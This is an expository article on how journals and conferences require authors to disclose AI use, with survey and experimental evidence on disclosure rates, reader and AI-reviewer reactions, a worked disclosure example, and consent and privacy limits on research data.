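*JAMA* has one of the most demanding disclosure rules. Authors must give the tool's name, version and developer, the dates of use, the purpose and the parts of the paper it affected. Yan and colleagues add that the journal prohibits using AI to draft opinion articles, letters and responses to reviewers, and discourages using it for references.

At the statistics editors' panel, an audience member explained why such a rule can be impossible to follow. The researcher had consulted many language models in about a hundred exchanges while working out a statistical model, and could no longer say which had contributed what. Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, recommended that the researcher report exactly that. Yulin Hswen of *JAMA* maintained that editors need the version, prompts and dates to evaluate and reproduce the work. Albert's advice is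 better if the records are already lost, but a researcher who is about to start would do better to follow Hswen's.

Mark Glickman, who chaired the panel, pointed out that authors who consult several models and keep the output they prefer may undermine their own statistical tests. Someone who tries twenty analyses will probably find one that looks impressive by chance, whether a person or a model proposed them. Readers can allow for this only if the authors disclose that they chose among many attempts.

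Where the statement appears determines who can use it. Only the journal's staff are likely to see a cover letter. According to *Generative AI policies for journals*, Elsevier's declaration appears in the published article, so every reader can find it, but a researcher who wants to repeat the study will look in the methods section. Enago's *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2026) reports that Wiley accepts a statement in the methods section, a disclosure or the acknowledgements, which lets authors disclose an important research use where few people will notice it.

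Disclosure to reviewers can also harm the author. Reviewers who read that a model translated the paper can infer that the author is probably not a native speaker of English, and some may mark the paper down for it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) suggests hiding disclosures about language help until the review is over. That seems right for editing and translation, which reviewers can judge from the text, but it would be wrong to hide the disclosure of an AI-generated data set.

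The rules also differ on failure to disclose AI use. ICMJE treats the omission itself as a fault that may require correction. ACM lists penalties, including rejection and retraction, only for problematic content that results from AI use. An author who hid a model's part in a correct analysis would therefore break ACM's rule but face no penalty stated in the policy.

### ICLR's rule for 2027

ICLR, the machine-learning conference, has one of the most specific disclosure rules so far. For 2026, it required authors to disclose any use of a language model in both the paper and the submission form. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which applies to the 2027 conference, still requires disclosure in both places, but the statement in the paper must now be a section. This section does not count towards the page limit.

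Authors must disclose AI use for twelve tasks:

- generating synthetic data (artificial data made to resemble real data)
- helping to develop theoretical models or conceptual frameworks
- formulating mathematical claims
- providing critical ingredients for proving those claims
- helping to write proofs
- proposing or refining hypotheses
- designing methods or experiments, or giving feedback on them
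- implementing methods
- helping with translation
- cleaning and reformatting data
- supporting the analysis of qualitative material, such as interviews
- interpreting results

ICLR recommends but does not require disclosure for another sixteen tasks. Some concern the text, such as drafting parts of the paper, editing for readability, formatting references and proposing a title. Others concern the literature, such as finding and summarizing earlier work. The rest include brainstorming, writing survey questions, transcribing recordings, making figures, suggesting experimental parameters and creating or editing code.

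Splitting "formulating claims", "critical ingredients" and "writing proofs" into separate tasks is sensible, because a statement that "AI assisted with the proofs" would not distinguish a model that supplied the idea a proof depends on from one that typed up an argument the authors already had. The treatment of code is less successful. Implementing a machine learning method usually means writing code, so the same work appears to fall under both a task that authors must disclose and one that they are only encouraged to disclose. As a result, only cautious authors will disclose it.

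ICLR also supplies a template, but does not require its exact wording. Authors first list the required tasks for which they used AI, then those for which they did not, then those that do not apply to the paper. Any recommended tasks come next. Authors then state that they reviewed all AI-assisted work and are asked to give details; one of ICLR's examples is that two authors tested the generated code. Finally, they accept responsibility.

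The list of tasks for which the authors did *not* use AI makes it harder to leave something out. Under the 2026 rule, if a paper mentioned only language editing, readers could not tell whether the authors had developed the hypothesis without AI or had failed to mention its help. Authors who follow the template have to put each required task in one of three groups. If a model proposed the hypothesis, they must either disclose it or write something false, and people are more reluctant to write a falsehood than to omit a fact. ICLR treats a substantial falsehood that a model introduced into a paper as an ethics violation and may desk-reject the paper for it.

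### What computer scientists expect

Mohapatra and Pruthi studied whether disclosure rules match what researchers want to know. They checked 65 leading computer science conferences in January 2026 and again in May. Only 35 had an AI disclosure policy. Some of the largest AI conferences, such as ICML and CVPR, did not have one.

Of the 35 policies, 29 borrowed closely from one of the field's professional societies, and 21 linked to, mentioned or quoted ACM's policy. A change to ACM's policy can therefore change the rules at about a third of the leading conferences. Some may change later than others, because a conference that copied the old text onto its own page will keep giving authors the old instructions until someone updates the page.

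The study found that no society policy gave specific guidance on which details a disclosure must contain. This slightly overstates the case for IEEE, the engineers' society. Xexéo cites guidance from its robotics branch that requires authors to name the AI system, identify the sections where they used it and briefly explain the level of use. Most of the other policies left authors to decide what a proper disclosure was.

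Mohapatra and Pruthi then surveyed 109 computer science researchers. Each rated 21 research tasks from 1 (authors need not disclose AI use) to 5 (disclosure is always necessary). They rated every task three times, at different levels of human involvement:

- **Assumed**, where the question did not mention human involvement.
- **High**, where the author provides most of the contribution and initiative and closely checks the AI's output.
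- **Low**, where the AI provides most of the contribution and the author checks it loosely.

The average rating was 2.95, close to "sometimes needed". To find out how much the task and the human involvement each mattered, the researchers used a linear mixed-effects model. Some people give high ratings to everything and others give low ones. If an analysis ignored this, the differences between people would look like random noise and could hide real differences between tasks. The model therefore gives each person a separate starting point and estimates how far each task and each level of involvement moves people's ratings up or down:

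$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{involvement}} + u_{\text{person}} + \epsilon$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the overall baseline. The other two $\beta$ terms are the effects of the task and of human involvement, which the model assumes are the same for everyone. The individual's tendency to rate high or low is $u_{\text{person}}$, and $\epsilon$ is whatever remains unexplained.

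Ratings were 0.49 points higher when the question specified low human involvement than when it left involvement open, and 0.44 points lower when it specified high involvement. For a task rated 3.0 with involvement left open, the model would predict about 3.5 if the researcher let the AI do most of the work and about 2.6 if the researcher stayed in charge. The difference of 0.93 is more than half the gap between the top-rated task, generating synthetic data (4.02), and finding relevant literature (2.46). These readers therefore cared a good deal about how authors worked with the AI, as well as what they used it for.

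The model simplifies by giving a single figure for each level of human involvement, though the effect of involvement varied by task. In data analysis, ratings rose most when human involvement dropped to low, perhaps because unsupervised analysis produces errors. In idea generation and research design, ratings changed more when involvement became high, which lowered them. Readers seem to worry less about where an idea came from once they know a person took charge of it.

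Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure mandatory for tasks with an average rating of 3.5 or more, recommended for those from 2.5 to 3.5, and optional below that. ICLR seems to have built on their work, though it set the bar lower. Its template closely follows the one they propose, and its lists run in much the same order as their ranking.

| Task | Survey's suggested level (average rating, where published) | ICLR 2027 |
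|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Mandatory (4.02) | Required |
| Proposing hypotheses | Mandatory (3.54) | Required |
| Developing theoretical models | Mandatory | Required |
| Translating a paper | Recommended (3.31) | Required |
| Cleaning data | Recommended (3.24) | Required |
| Designing methods or experiments | Recommended | Required |
| Making or changing figures | Recommended (3.00) | Recommended |
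| Creating or editing code | Recommended (2.96) | Recommended |
| Drafting parts of a paper | Recommended | Recommended |
| Finding relevant literature | Optional (2.46) | Recommended |
| Editing for readability, formatting references | Optional | Recommended |

Only three tasks in the survey reached the mandatory level. ICLR requires disclosure for those and four more from the survey. All seven scored significantly higher than the middle-ranked task, which was suggesting experimental parameters. An eighth task, help with recognizing patterns in data, also did, but it is on neither of ICLR's lists, though "interpreting results" may cover some of it. ICLR also added the mathematical tasks, which the survey did not ask about.

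ICLR's lists, however, are based only on the task, not on how much a human was involved. The recommended list covers both an author who asked a model to fix one line of code and an author who never opened the file. Their disclosures would differ only where the template invites them to elaborate on how they reviewed the work, which is also the part that takes the most effort to write.

Some 71% of respondents expected authors to accept responsibility in the statement, and 62% wanted to know the extent of human oversight. Fewer than half wanted the name of the model, although publishers commonly ask for it. The study's explanation is that a few commercial models dominate and perform about equally well. That is reasonable for editing, but not for research uses, because a researcher who wants to repeat an analysis needs to know which version of the model produced it.

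The respondents cared least about a list of tasks for which the authors had not used AI. They probably undervalued it, for the reason given above, and Mohapatra and Pruthi still included one in their template.

The survey is a poor guide to what experienced scientists think. The average respondent was under 27, about two-thirds had three years' research experience or less, and 56 of the 109 had spent less than a year reviewing papers. They also chose to take part, so they probably cared about the subject more than most. A journal in medicine or history could repeat the survey with its own readers and might well get a different ranking.

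### Standard vocabularies for AI use

Even with a good list of tasks, authors describe their AI use in their own words, which makes statements hard to compare. Several groups have proposed a fixed vocabulary, and Xexéo describes three that came before his own. The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework gives authors headings such as methodology, data analysis, interpretation and translation, and produces a short statement that software can partly read. With GAIDeT, authors likewise state which activities AI contributed to, which is meant to replace vague phrases about "improving clarity". DAISY is a form designed with authors. When its developers tested it, they found that it made disclosures more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable.

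Xexéo's scheme describes a document, or any part of it down to a paragraph, with a short code. Its core has three scales:

- **Form**, from F0 for no change to F4 for restructuring the whole argument. Spelling, grammar and local style come between.
- **Generation**, from G0 for text that a person wrote to G5 for text from an automated pipeline with several steps. G2 is a simple prompt, and G4 a long conversation.
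- **Evaluation**, from E0 for no review to E4 for independent or multi-stage checking.

An extended version adds three more. Intent runs from I0 (unspecified) to I4 (help with ideas or arguments), control from C0 (fully human) to C4 (largely autonomous), and traceability from T0 (no record) to T4 (a record that outsiders can verify). Xexéo rates his own paper F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, T2. These ratings mean that he restructured and wrote it through a long conversation with a model, which also helped with the ideas. He guided the process, reviewed the whole text and kept part of the record.

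Keeping the scales separate is useful because neither a text's polish nor its origin in a model shows how carefully someone reviewed it. But more scales require authors to make more decisions, and Xexéo concedes that if authors cannot reliably tell neighbouring levels apart, their codes will only look exact. In any heavily edited paper, for example, authors have to judge where local style ends and global restructuring begins.

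David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who write on research ethics, are wary of requiring too much disclosure. They would require it only when AI use is intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work. This test would spare authors much paperwork, but it lets them judge for themselves what is significant, and those with the most to hide will tend to decide that their use was not.

The International Science Council, the Committee on Publication Ethics, the publishers' association STM and the Global Young Academy back a broader effort to agree on one standard, according to STM's *AI disclosure in research*. Members of the effort's core team write in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) that researchers, publishers and institutions are struggling with inconsistent expectations. The first round of consultation began with an overview by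 Weaver and Seghers (2025), *Preparatory reading on criteria for and approaches to AI disclosure*. For the second round, the International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) limits the first version of the standard to peer-reviewed articles and leaves grant proposals, data sets, code and review reports for later, because agreement on articles alone is already difficult.

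### A vague disclosure and an adequate one

Suppose that three researchers ask 1,200 nurses who stopped working night shifts to explain why in their own words. A language model sorts the answers into six reasons. The paper reports that pay was the most common reason, with 360 answers, followed by childcare with 300. The authors could write:

> The authors used ChatGPT to help analyze data and make the manuscript more readable. They reviewed and edited the output and take full responsibility for the article's content.

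This statement gives the tool and its purposes and accepts responsibility, so it would look acceptable to many editors. A reader learns almost nothing from it about whether to believe the result. An adequate version would be longer:

> We used GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) between 2 and 11 September 2026. The model sorted all 1,200 answers into six reasons. R.K. and M.D. labelled a random 200 answers without seeing the model's labels, and agreed on a label for each. The model's label matched theirs for 180. In 10 of the 20 mismatches, the model labelled an answer about childcare as one about pay. M.D. therefore read all 421 answers that the model had labelled as pay, and moved 61 of them to childcare. In the other 10 mismatches, the model chose a reason other than pay, and we did not recheck those categories. The model also read the full data set and proposed that nurses with long commutes stop soonest.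 We tested this hypothesis on the same data. The model wrote the code for the test, and R.K. checked the code on invented data with a known effect. The model edited the English throughout. We did not use AI to generate data or interpret the results. The prompts, labels and code are in the study's archive. We take responsibility for the whole paper.

With the second version, a reader can estimate how many errors remain. Ten uncorrected mismatches in a sample of 200 is 5%, or about 60 wrong labels among the 1,200 answers. Pay also leads childcare by 60 answers, so childcare would tie with pay only if nearly all the wrong labels were on childcare answers that the model had put under some third reason. The reader can check in the archive whether the ten mismatches fit this pattern. If they do, the paper's main finding is in doubt.

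A reader can also see that the finding about journeys to work is tentative. The model derived the hypothesis from the same data that the authors used to test it, so the test would probably have supported it even if the pattern was a coincidence. Someone would have to test it on other nurses. A reader could not learn this from the first version, which puts the model's work under "data analysis".

Disclosure also lets other researchers repeat the work, within limits. The European Commission reminds researchers that a generative model may give different outputs for the same input, so another team using the same prompts might get slightly different labels. The company may also have withdrawn the model before another team tries to repeat the work. Others could still use the saved labels to check the original sorting by hand.

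Xexéo's core code for the paper's text would be F3, G0, E3, meaning that people wrote it, a model polished the style and the authors reviewed all of it. This would be accurate but would leave out the 1,200 labels. The extended code could record that AI helped with an idea, but not that the authors tested the idea on the same data it came from. For research uses, a few sentences of prose are more informative than the code.

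A team that kept notes could write the longer statement in perhaps half an hour, but one that did not would need much longer. Readers must still take part of it on trust, because nobody outside the team can confirm that M.D. read all 421 answers. However, the archive records which 61 labels changed, and an editor with doubts knows whom to ask.

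## Whether disclosure works

Few authors write a disclosure as full as the second one about the nurses, and in most fields few write any. Estimates of the share of papers with a disclosure range from about one in a thousand published papers to nearly two-thirds of the submissions to one conference.

### How many authors disclose

The lowest figure comes from *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025). He and Bu checked 5,114 leading journals for AI policies in January 2025 and found that about 70% had one. Of those policies, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. They then estimated how much AI-assisted text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025.

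Their method relies on the fact that people and language models use adjectives at different rates. Let $P_H(w)$ be the frequency of an adjective $w$ in human writing and $P_{AI}(w)$ its frequency in AI writing. In a collection where a share $\alpha$ of the text is AI writing, the frequency should be

$$P(w) = (1-\alpha)\,P_H(w) + \alpha\,P_{AI}(w)$$

Suppose "intricate" accounts for 1 in 1,000 of the adjectives people write and 11 in 1,000 of those a model writes. If it accounts for 3 in 1,000 in one month's abstracts, $\alpha$ is 20%. He and Bu used all the adjectives together and chose the $\alpha$ that made the observed counts most probable. The result describes a whole group of papers and cannot be used to tell which ones involved AI, or whether a model polished a text or drafted it.

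The AI share grew from 2023 onwards, about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Nearly all the policies allow AI writing, so there was little reason to expect them to slow its growth, though He and Bu's title treats the similar growth as a failure. A fairer test of the policies is whether authors disclose AI writing.

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for disclosures of AI help with writing. They used a program to find the names of AI tools near words such as "use" and "assist", and a language model to check whether each passage disclosed help with writing rather than with research. Only 76 papers, or 0.1%, disclosed help with writing in their methods or acknowledgements. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, about 40 papers still showed statistical signs of AI writing for every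 one that disclosed it.

About two-thirds of the 76 papers were in journals with an AI policy, which is close to the share of journals that had one. The policies therefore made no visible difference to disclosure, although 76 papers are too few to rule out a modest effect. The ratio of 40 to 1 does not measure how many authors broke a rule, because many publishers exempt grammar checks and some of the papers probably came out before their journal had a policy.

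Most of the papers He and Bu could download were open-access. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) sampled 12,866 engineering articles, including many from subscription journals, and found more disclosure. One article from 2023 disclosed AI help with writing, as did 1.1% of those from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025. Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration, published 79 of the 98 articles with a statement. In 2025, 7.0% of its sampled articles had one, compared with 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Statements were similarly concentrated in medical education, where *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found them in 51 of 2,046 articles, and a single journal had published 24 of the 51.

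BMJ Group has required authors to disclose and describe their AI use since April 2024, according to *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues). *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts. The JAMA Network has asked authors about AI since 2023, and the share of manuscripts with disclosed use rose from 1.6% to 4.2% by 2025, according to HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review*.

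AlFayyad and colleagues compare their figure with earlier estimates of AI use, which range from 28% to 76%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because surveys count anyone who uses AI in their work, even if they wrote the manuscript in question without it. The American Association for Cancer Research made a closer comparison by running a detector on its own submissions. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes *Nature*'s report that 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024 probably contained AI text. Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the association required it.

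Computer science conferences have much higher disclosure rates. Mohapatra and Pruthi collected 13,867 disclosure statements from two of them. They found statements in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

| Count | How authors could disclose | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu: journal articles, early 2025 | As each journal asked, if it asked | 0.43% |
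| Cokyasar: engineering articles, 2025 | As each journal asked; separate declaration at Elsevier | 3.7% |
| HighWire Press: JAMA Network manuscripts, 2025 | Compulsory question | 4.2% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues: BMJ Group manuscripts | Compulsory question | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi: EMNLP 2025 papers | Checklist or main text | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi: ICLR 2026 submissions | Separate section encouraged | 64% |

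The decision by He and Bu to count only help with writing explains very little of this range, because 96.5% of the ICLR statements mention editing. Timing explains some of it, since disclosure was rising everywhere and the conference papers are among the most recent. Elsevier's figures suggest that a labelled place for the statement also helps. But BMJ Group and the JAMA Network ask every author about AI use and still get single-digit disclosure rates, so the research field probably matters too. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite survey evidence that researchers in quantitative fields such as computer science are more open about both using AI and disclosing it.

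### What the statements contain

Most of the conference statements are of little use to readers. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 98% of those at EMNLP and 77% of those at ICLR lacked a declaration that the authors took responsibility. The conferences hold authors responsible whether or not they write this sentence, so the omission matters less than it seems to. It is more worrying that the statements mostly cover the uses readers care least about. Only 2.1% of the ICLR statements mentioned synthetic data, which ranked first in the survey of what authors should disclose. Perhaps few authors generated any, and a count of statements cannot show how many did so without disclosing it.

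Mohapatra and Pruthi also found an identical statement in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. It said that the model had helped only with language, not with the ideas or analysis, and that the authors took full responsibility. The statement was good by the usual standards, but it is hard to believe that all 95 groups had used AI in exactly this way, and a detector flagged the statement itself as AI-written.

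Authors seem to disclose more when the form asks for more. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read the statements in 160 submissions to ICLR 2027, which has the task-by-task rule described earlier. Sixty-one disclosed only help with the text and similar chores. Another 37 disclosed help with code, 37 disclosed help with the research itself, such as interpreting results, and 24 disclosed that an AI did research work largely on its own. Thus 61% of the submissions disclosed more than help with the text, whereas only 16% of the previous year's statements mentioned code.

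The two studies used different categories, and AI agents became much more capable in between, so the improvement in disclosure cannot be attributed entirely to the new rule. Some statements were still vague. One gave "data generation" as a use without specifying which data the model had generated or why.

### Why authors stay silent

The Oxford University Press survey found that many authors do not know what they should disclose. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, adds that journals do not explain how they will judge a disclosure. Authors may fear that reviewers will mark down a polished paper if they learn that AI helped with it, or that a journal will ask why they did not use AI if they report important results in awkward English.

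Others see nothing to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which authors' reasons for not disclosing included that they judged their use appropriate and that they believed such use had become normal. *The Disclosure Tax* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) gives the best argument for this view. Mathematicians do not usually report which software checked a calculation or which colleague suggested an idea. They report what affects how a reader should evaluate the result, and a reader can check a proof without knowing where it came from.

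The essay nevertheless argues for disclosure, and attributes most non-disclosure to incentives. Authors get no reward for disclosing, and a sceptical reviewer may penalise them for it. In mathematics, authors worry mainly that if they disclose that a model helped to carry out a proof, readers will assume it also had the idea. If everyone disclosed, a statement would attract no more attention than a citation to a software package. Until then, those who disclose first take these risks, so each author has a reason to wait for the others. If authors keep waiting, the essay predicts, a scandal over concealed use will set the norm.

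### How readers react

Authors have some grounds for this fear. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Disclosing AI use reduced trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less if AI had helped with the grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

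Softer wording did not prevent the fall in trust, even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output. Participants who often used AI themselves reacted the same way. Trust fell further if someone else exposed the use of AI.

That last result seems to favour disclosure, but only if exposure is likely. Suppose an author loses 2 points of trust by disclosing and 6 by being exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. With 40 apparent users for every one who discloses, few authors can expect to be exposed.

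Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, reached a more encouraging result with 69 readers who knew machine learning. Each reader assessed abstracts of three kinds: the authors' original, a version that a model had edited, and one that a model had written from the full paper. About half the readers learned which kind they were reading and the rest had to guess. On a scale from −2 to +2, their average trust was as follows:

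| Abstract | Readers who were told | Readers who guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Edited by a model | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Written by a model | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Readers who knew the origin of an abstract tended to trust it more, but knowing made almost no difference when a model had written all of it. When readers could compare all three versions, 55% of those who knew the origins preferred the edited one. Those who had to guess showed no clear preference.

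The two sets of results conflict most sharply over editing. In Arizona, even disclosing AI proofreading reduced trust, whereas Akpinar and colleagues' informed readers trusted the edited abstracts as much as the human ones. One likely reason is that the comparison groups differed. Students who were told nothing about AI had little reason to suspect their professor of using it. Akpinar and colleagues' uninformed readers knew that a model might have written the abstract, because the survey asked them to judge whether it had, and many spent their effort looking for clues. Disclosure may therefore reduce trust among readers who suspect nothing and restore some of it among those who already suspect AI. The second situation becomes more realistic as more readers assume that a model was involved.

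In addition, the Arizona participants mostly judged a person or a firm, while the machine learning readers judged a text. The second study was also small and used a model that is weak by present standards.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment with news articles in which long disclosures reduced readers' trust but one-line disclosures did not. Both kinds led readers to check sources more often, and the long ones had a larger effect. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the long version. Disclosure in science should lead readers to check more, so some loss of trust may be reasonable, but it is unfair when careful authors lose as much trust as careless ones. Mirończuk describes an experiment in which 402 American lay people trusted a researcher less for delegating work to a language model than for delegating it to a doctoral student. The participants had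 no information about whether anyone had checked the work.

Authors care most about how reviewers respond to disclosure, but Leysen and colleagues found no study that tests whether a disclosure statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. They instead tested AI reviewers, which some conferences have begun to use. Six AI systems rated versions of 150 of the ICLR submissions that differed only in the disclosure statement, on a scale from 0 to 10. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. Three of the six systems gave lower ratings, by roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points, when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and the authors had reviewed its work. All six gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything.

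Small penalties like these can decide whether a conference accepts a paper. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings. In the simulation, a single accepted paper disclosed agent use while the others reported no AI. With the three reviewers that penalized agents, disclosure raised the paper's chance of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points more than a second review alone would. If every paper disclosed agent use and lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change. The essay on mathematicians describes the same waiting problem, but here the first to disclose could lose a publication. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep the statement but hide it from AI reviewers, which would remove the penalty while still informing readers.

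### The case for detailed, compulsory disclosure

Kretschmer urgently wants mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. The SODA conference already required disclosure in 2026, but Kretschmer found the mandate too vague to be useful. Even among well-meaning authors, only a few gave enough detail to help reviewers. Kretschmer also wants mathematicians to treat disclosure as part of the research, and opens the essay with a short example that lists four uses of a model, such as finding historical examples and recalling words from their definitions, and states that a person did all the writing.

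Disclosure mainly helps reviewers decide where to direct their attention. In *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, Leung (2026) argues on behalf of the medical publisher JMIR that reviewers need to know what AI did, where, and who verified it, so that they can spend their limited time on the science. For example, a reviewer may have six hours to check a forty-page proof. If the authors disclose that a model supplied the argument on page 31 and that only one of them has checked it, the reviewer can start there. Without this information, the reviewer will probably start on page 1, where the writing is likely to be most polished. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) also recommends a disclosure section to make reviewing easier, along with formal proofs where feasible.

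Reviewers don't examine everything in a paper, and they choose what to check better when they have some idea of where the errors are likely to be. Disclosure can help with that. Opponents object that a proof is right or wrong whoever found it, so knowing its origin can only prejudice the reviewer. Leysen and colleagues similarly argue that reviewers of experiments should examine the work and ignore who or what did it, just as they should not mark a paper down because a master's student collected the data. This objection is stronger against using disclosure to set the score than against using it to decide what to check, and reviewers can keep disclosure from affecting the score by lowering a rating only for faults they find.

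A mandate also does little to stop dishonest authors. A longer form would not have deterred the group that sent SODA a paper it had never read. Honest authors would do the extra work, and those who write in a second language would do it most often because they use the models more. In the engineering abstracts Cokyasar studied, words typical of AI writing rose 88% above their earlier trend when the corresponding author worked in a country whose main research language is not English, compared with 58% elsewhere. A rule can reduce this burden by requiring only one line about translation and keeping the detailed questions for research uses, where second-language authors have no more to explain than anyone else.

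### What a statement cannot show

Mirończuk supports documenting methods but doubts that any statement can show whether authors understand their own claims. In the nurses' study, M.D. may have read all 421 answers about pay and still be unable to explain why six categories were better than eight, or why an answer about the cost of childcare belongs under childcare and not pay. A few questions would reveal this more readily than a longer disclosure, which would not reveal it at all. Mirończuk suggests questioning authors live, without a model to help them, about their evidence, assumptions and choice of methods, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether this works or is fair.

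*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) proposes the simpler rule that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. It treats a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, Anthropic should have held back its 3-SAT proof, although people can use the theorem without understanding why it is true. The rule makes more sense as a condition for authorship than for releasing a result.

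Live questioning would also take a lot of time. ICLR 2026 had more than 19,000 submissions, and half an hour for each would take nearly 10,000 hours. A conference could question only researchers whose papers were accepted, many of whom come to present their work anyway. Fairness is a harder problem, because a researcher may understand a proof perfectly but explain it badly in English. Written answers would not help, since a model could write them. Examiners who speak the researcher's language would solve the problem, but a journal with authors in eighty countries will often struggle to find them.

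Even a perfect test of understanding would not replace disclosure. Readers of the nurses' study would still need to know where the hypothesis about long commutes came from.

### Reviewers who decline AI-written papers

Some reviewers are responding to AI-generated prose themselves rather than waiting for journals to act. *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (Hullman and Siddiq, 2026), by two US professors, invites reviewers to decline any paper whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. The professors argue that reviewers volunteer their time on the assumption that authors chose each claim deliberately and are ready to defend it. Heavy use of AI prose weakens that assumption. Because expert judgement is scarce and submissions are rising fast, reviewers may reasonably give their time to papers whose authors were more clearly involved.

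The commitment is limited. Hullman and Siddiq accept that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and do not want journals to accept or reject papers on that basis alone. They do not excuse reviewers who break confidentiality by uploading manuscripts to a detector. They want to push journals and conferences to find better assurance before sending papers out for review. A reviewer who declines does not formally wrong the author, because nobody is entitled to a particular volunteer's time.

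But reviewers may choose the wrong papers. Invitations to review often include only the title and abstract, and Akpinar and colleagues' uninformed readers recognized only 3 of the 33 abstracts that a model had written entirely. They also thought that a model had written or edited 18 of the 32 human ones. One reader first took a human abstract for the work of a non-native speaker, then decided that a model might have written it. If many reviewers act on such impressions, editors will find it harder to get expert reviews for people who write in a second language, whether or not those people used AI.

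Even a correct guess about whether a model wrote the prose can mislead readers about who did the thinking. A chemist may write a whole paper in Portuguese, weigh each claim, and then have a model translate it into English. The model generated the English prose, but the chemist made all the judgements. Another author may ask a model for the argument and then rewrite it by hand, and no reviewer would object to the prose.

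Disclosure could help the chemist. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that a statement written in advance can serve as evidence if someone later accuses an author of using AI improperly. But they also suggest that conferences hide disclosures about language help during review, and a reviewer who cannot see that a model only translated the paper may decline it. The editor could resolve this by reading the statement and telling reviewers that the authors wrote the paper themselves and checked the final text, without mentioning the translation. The chemist would need to have kept the Portuguese draft in case the editor asked for it.

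## Limits on using data about people with AI tools

The statement from the nurses' study covered in detail what the researchers did with the model, but not whether the nurses had agreed to it. All 1,200 answers went to a company's servers, and some may have mentioned a sick child or a bad manager. If the consent form promised that only the research team would read the answers, the team broke that promise, even if it checked the labels carefully afterwards.

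Authors can check and disclose their own work, but permission to use data about people has to come from others.

### Where permission comes from

A consent form describes what researchers will do with people's data, and participants agree only to those uses. An ethics committee, which American universities call an institutional review board, judges whether the form is honest and the risks are acceptable. The committee can sometimes waive consent, for instance when a study carries minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver.

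Researchers who want to use data that somebody else collected also need the holder's permission. This may be a licence, which sets the same terms for everyone who downloads the data, or a data use agreement, which the individual researcher signs, usually along with their university.

Privacy law applies even if no one has signed an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance page from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, lists the American rules that AI projects may have to follow. They include the federal regulations on research with human subjects, the health privacy law HIPAA, and Certificates of Confidentiality. With a few exceptions, a certificate forbids researchers to disclose identifiable, sensitive information to anyone unconnected with the research.

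Each of these permissions is required, so a valid licence cannot make up for missing consent. When a university deposits genomic data with NIH, it expresses the participants' consent as a data use limitation. The broadest standard category is "general research use", for which NIH sets no limits beyond the data use agreement. Another restricts the data to health, medical and biomedical purposes. The consent people gave when they donated blood for heart research in 2012 can therefore still limit how researchers use a model to analyse their DNA in 2026, although few of them can have had language models in mind.

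### Prompts, training and sharing

Typing data into an online chatbot sends a copy to the company that runs it, which researchers may not expect if they think of the chatbot as a tool like a spreadsheet on their laptop. NIH warns that investigators may unintentionally disclose research data if they send it to an outside AI provider, whether as input or for training. The risk is lower if the company deletes the data after a month and never trains on it, but the company has still received the data, as it would a confidential manuscript or grant application entered into the chatbot.

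AI agents make it easier to share people's data by accident. A coding agent that can read a project folder may open a patient file to find out why a program crashed, and send the contents to the AI company's servers. This has the same effect as typing the data into a prompt.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This raises a different problem because the parameters, which mostly capture general patterns, can also store particular passages from the training data. Researchers call this memorisation. Recovering the passages by querying the model is called extraction. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT, a commercial product, for about $200.

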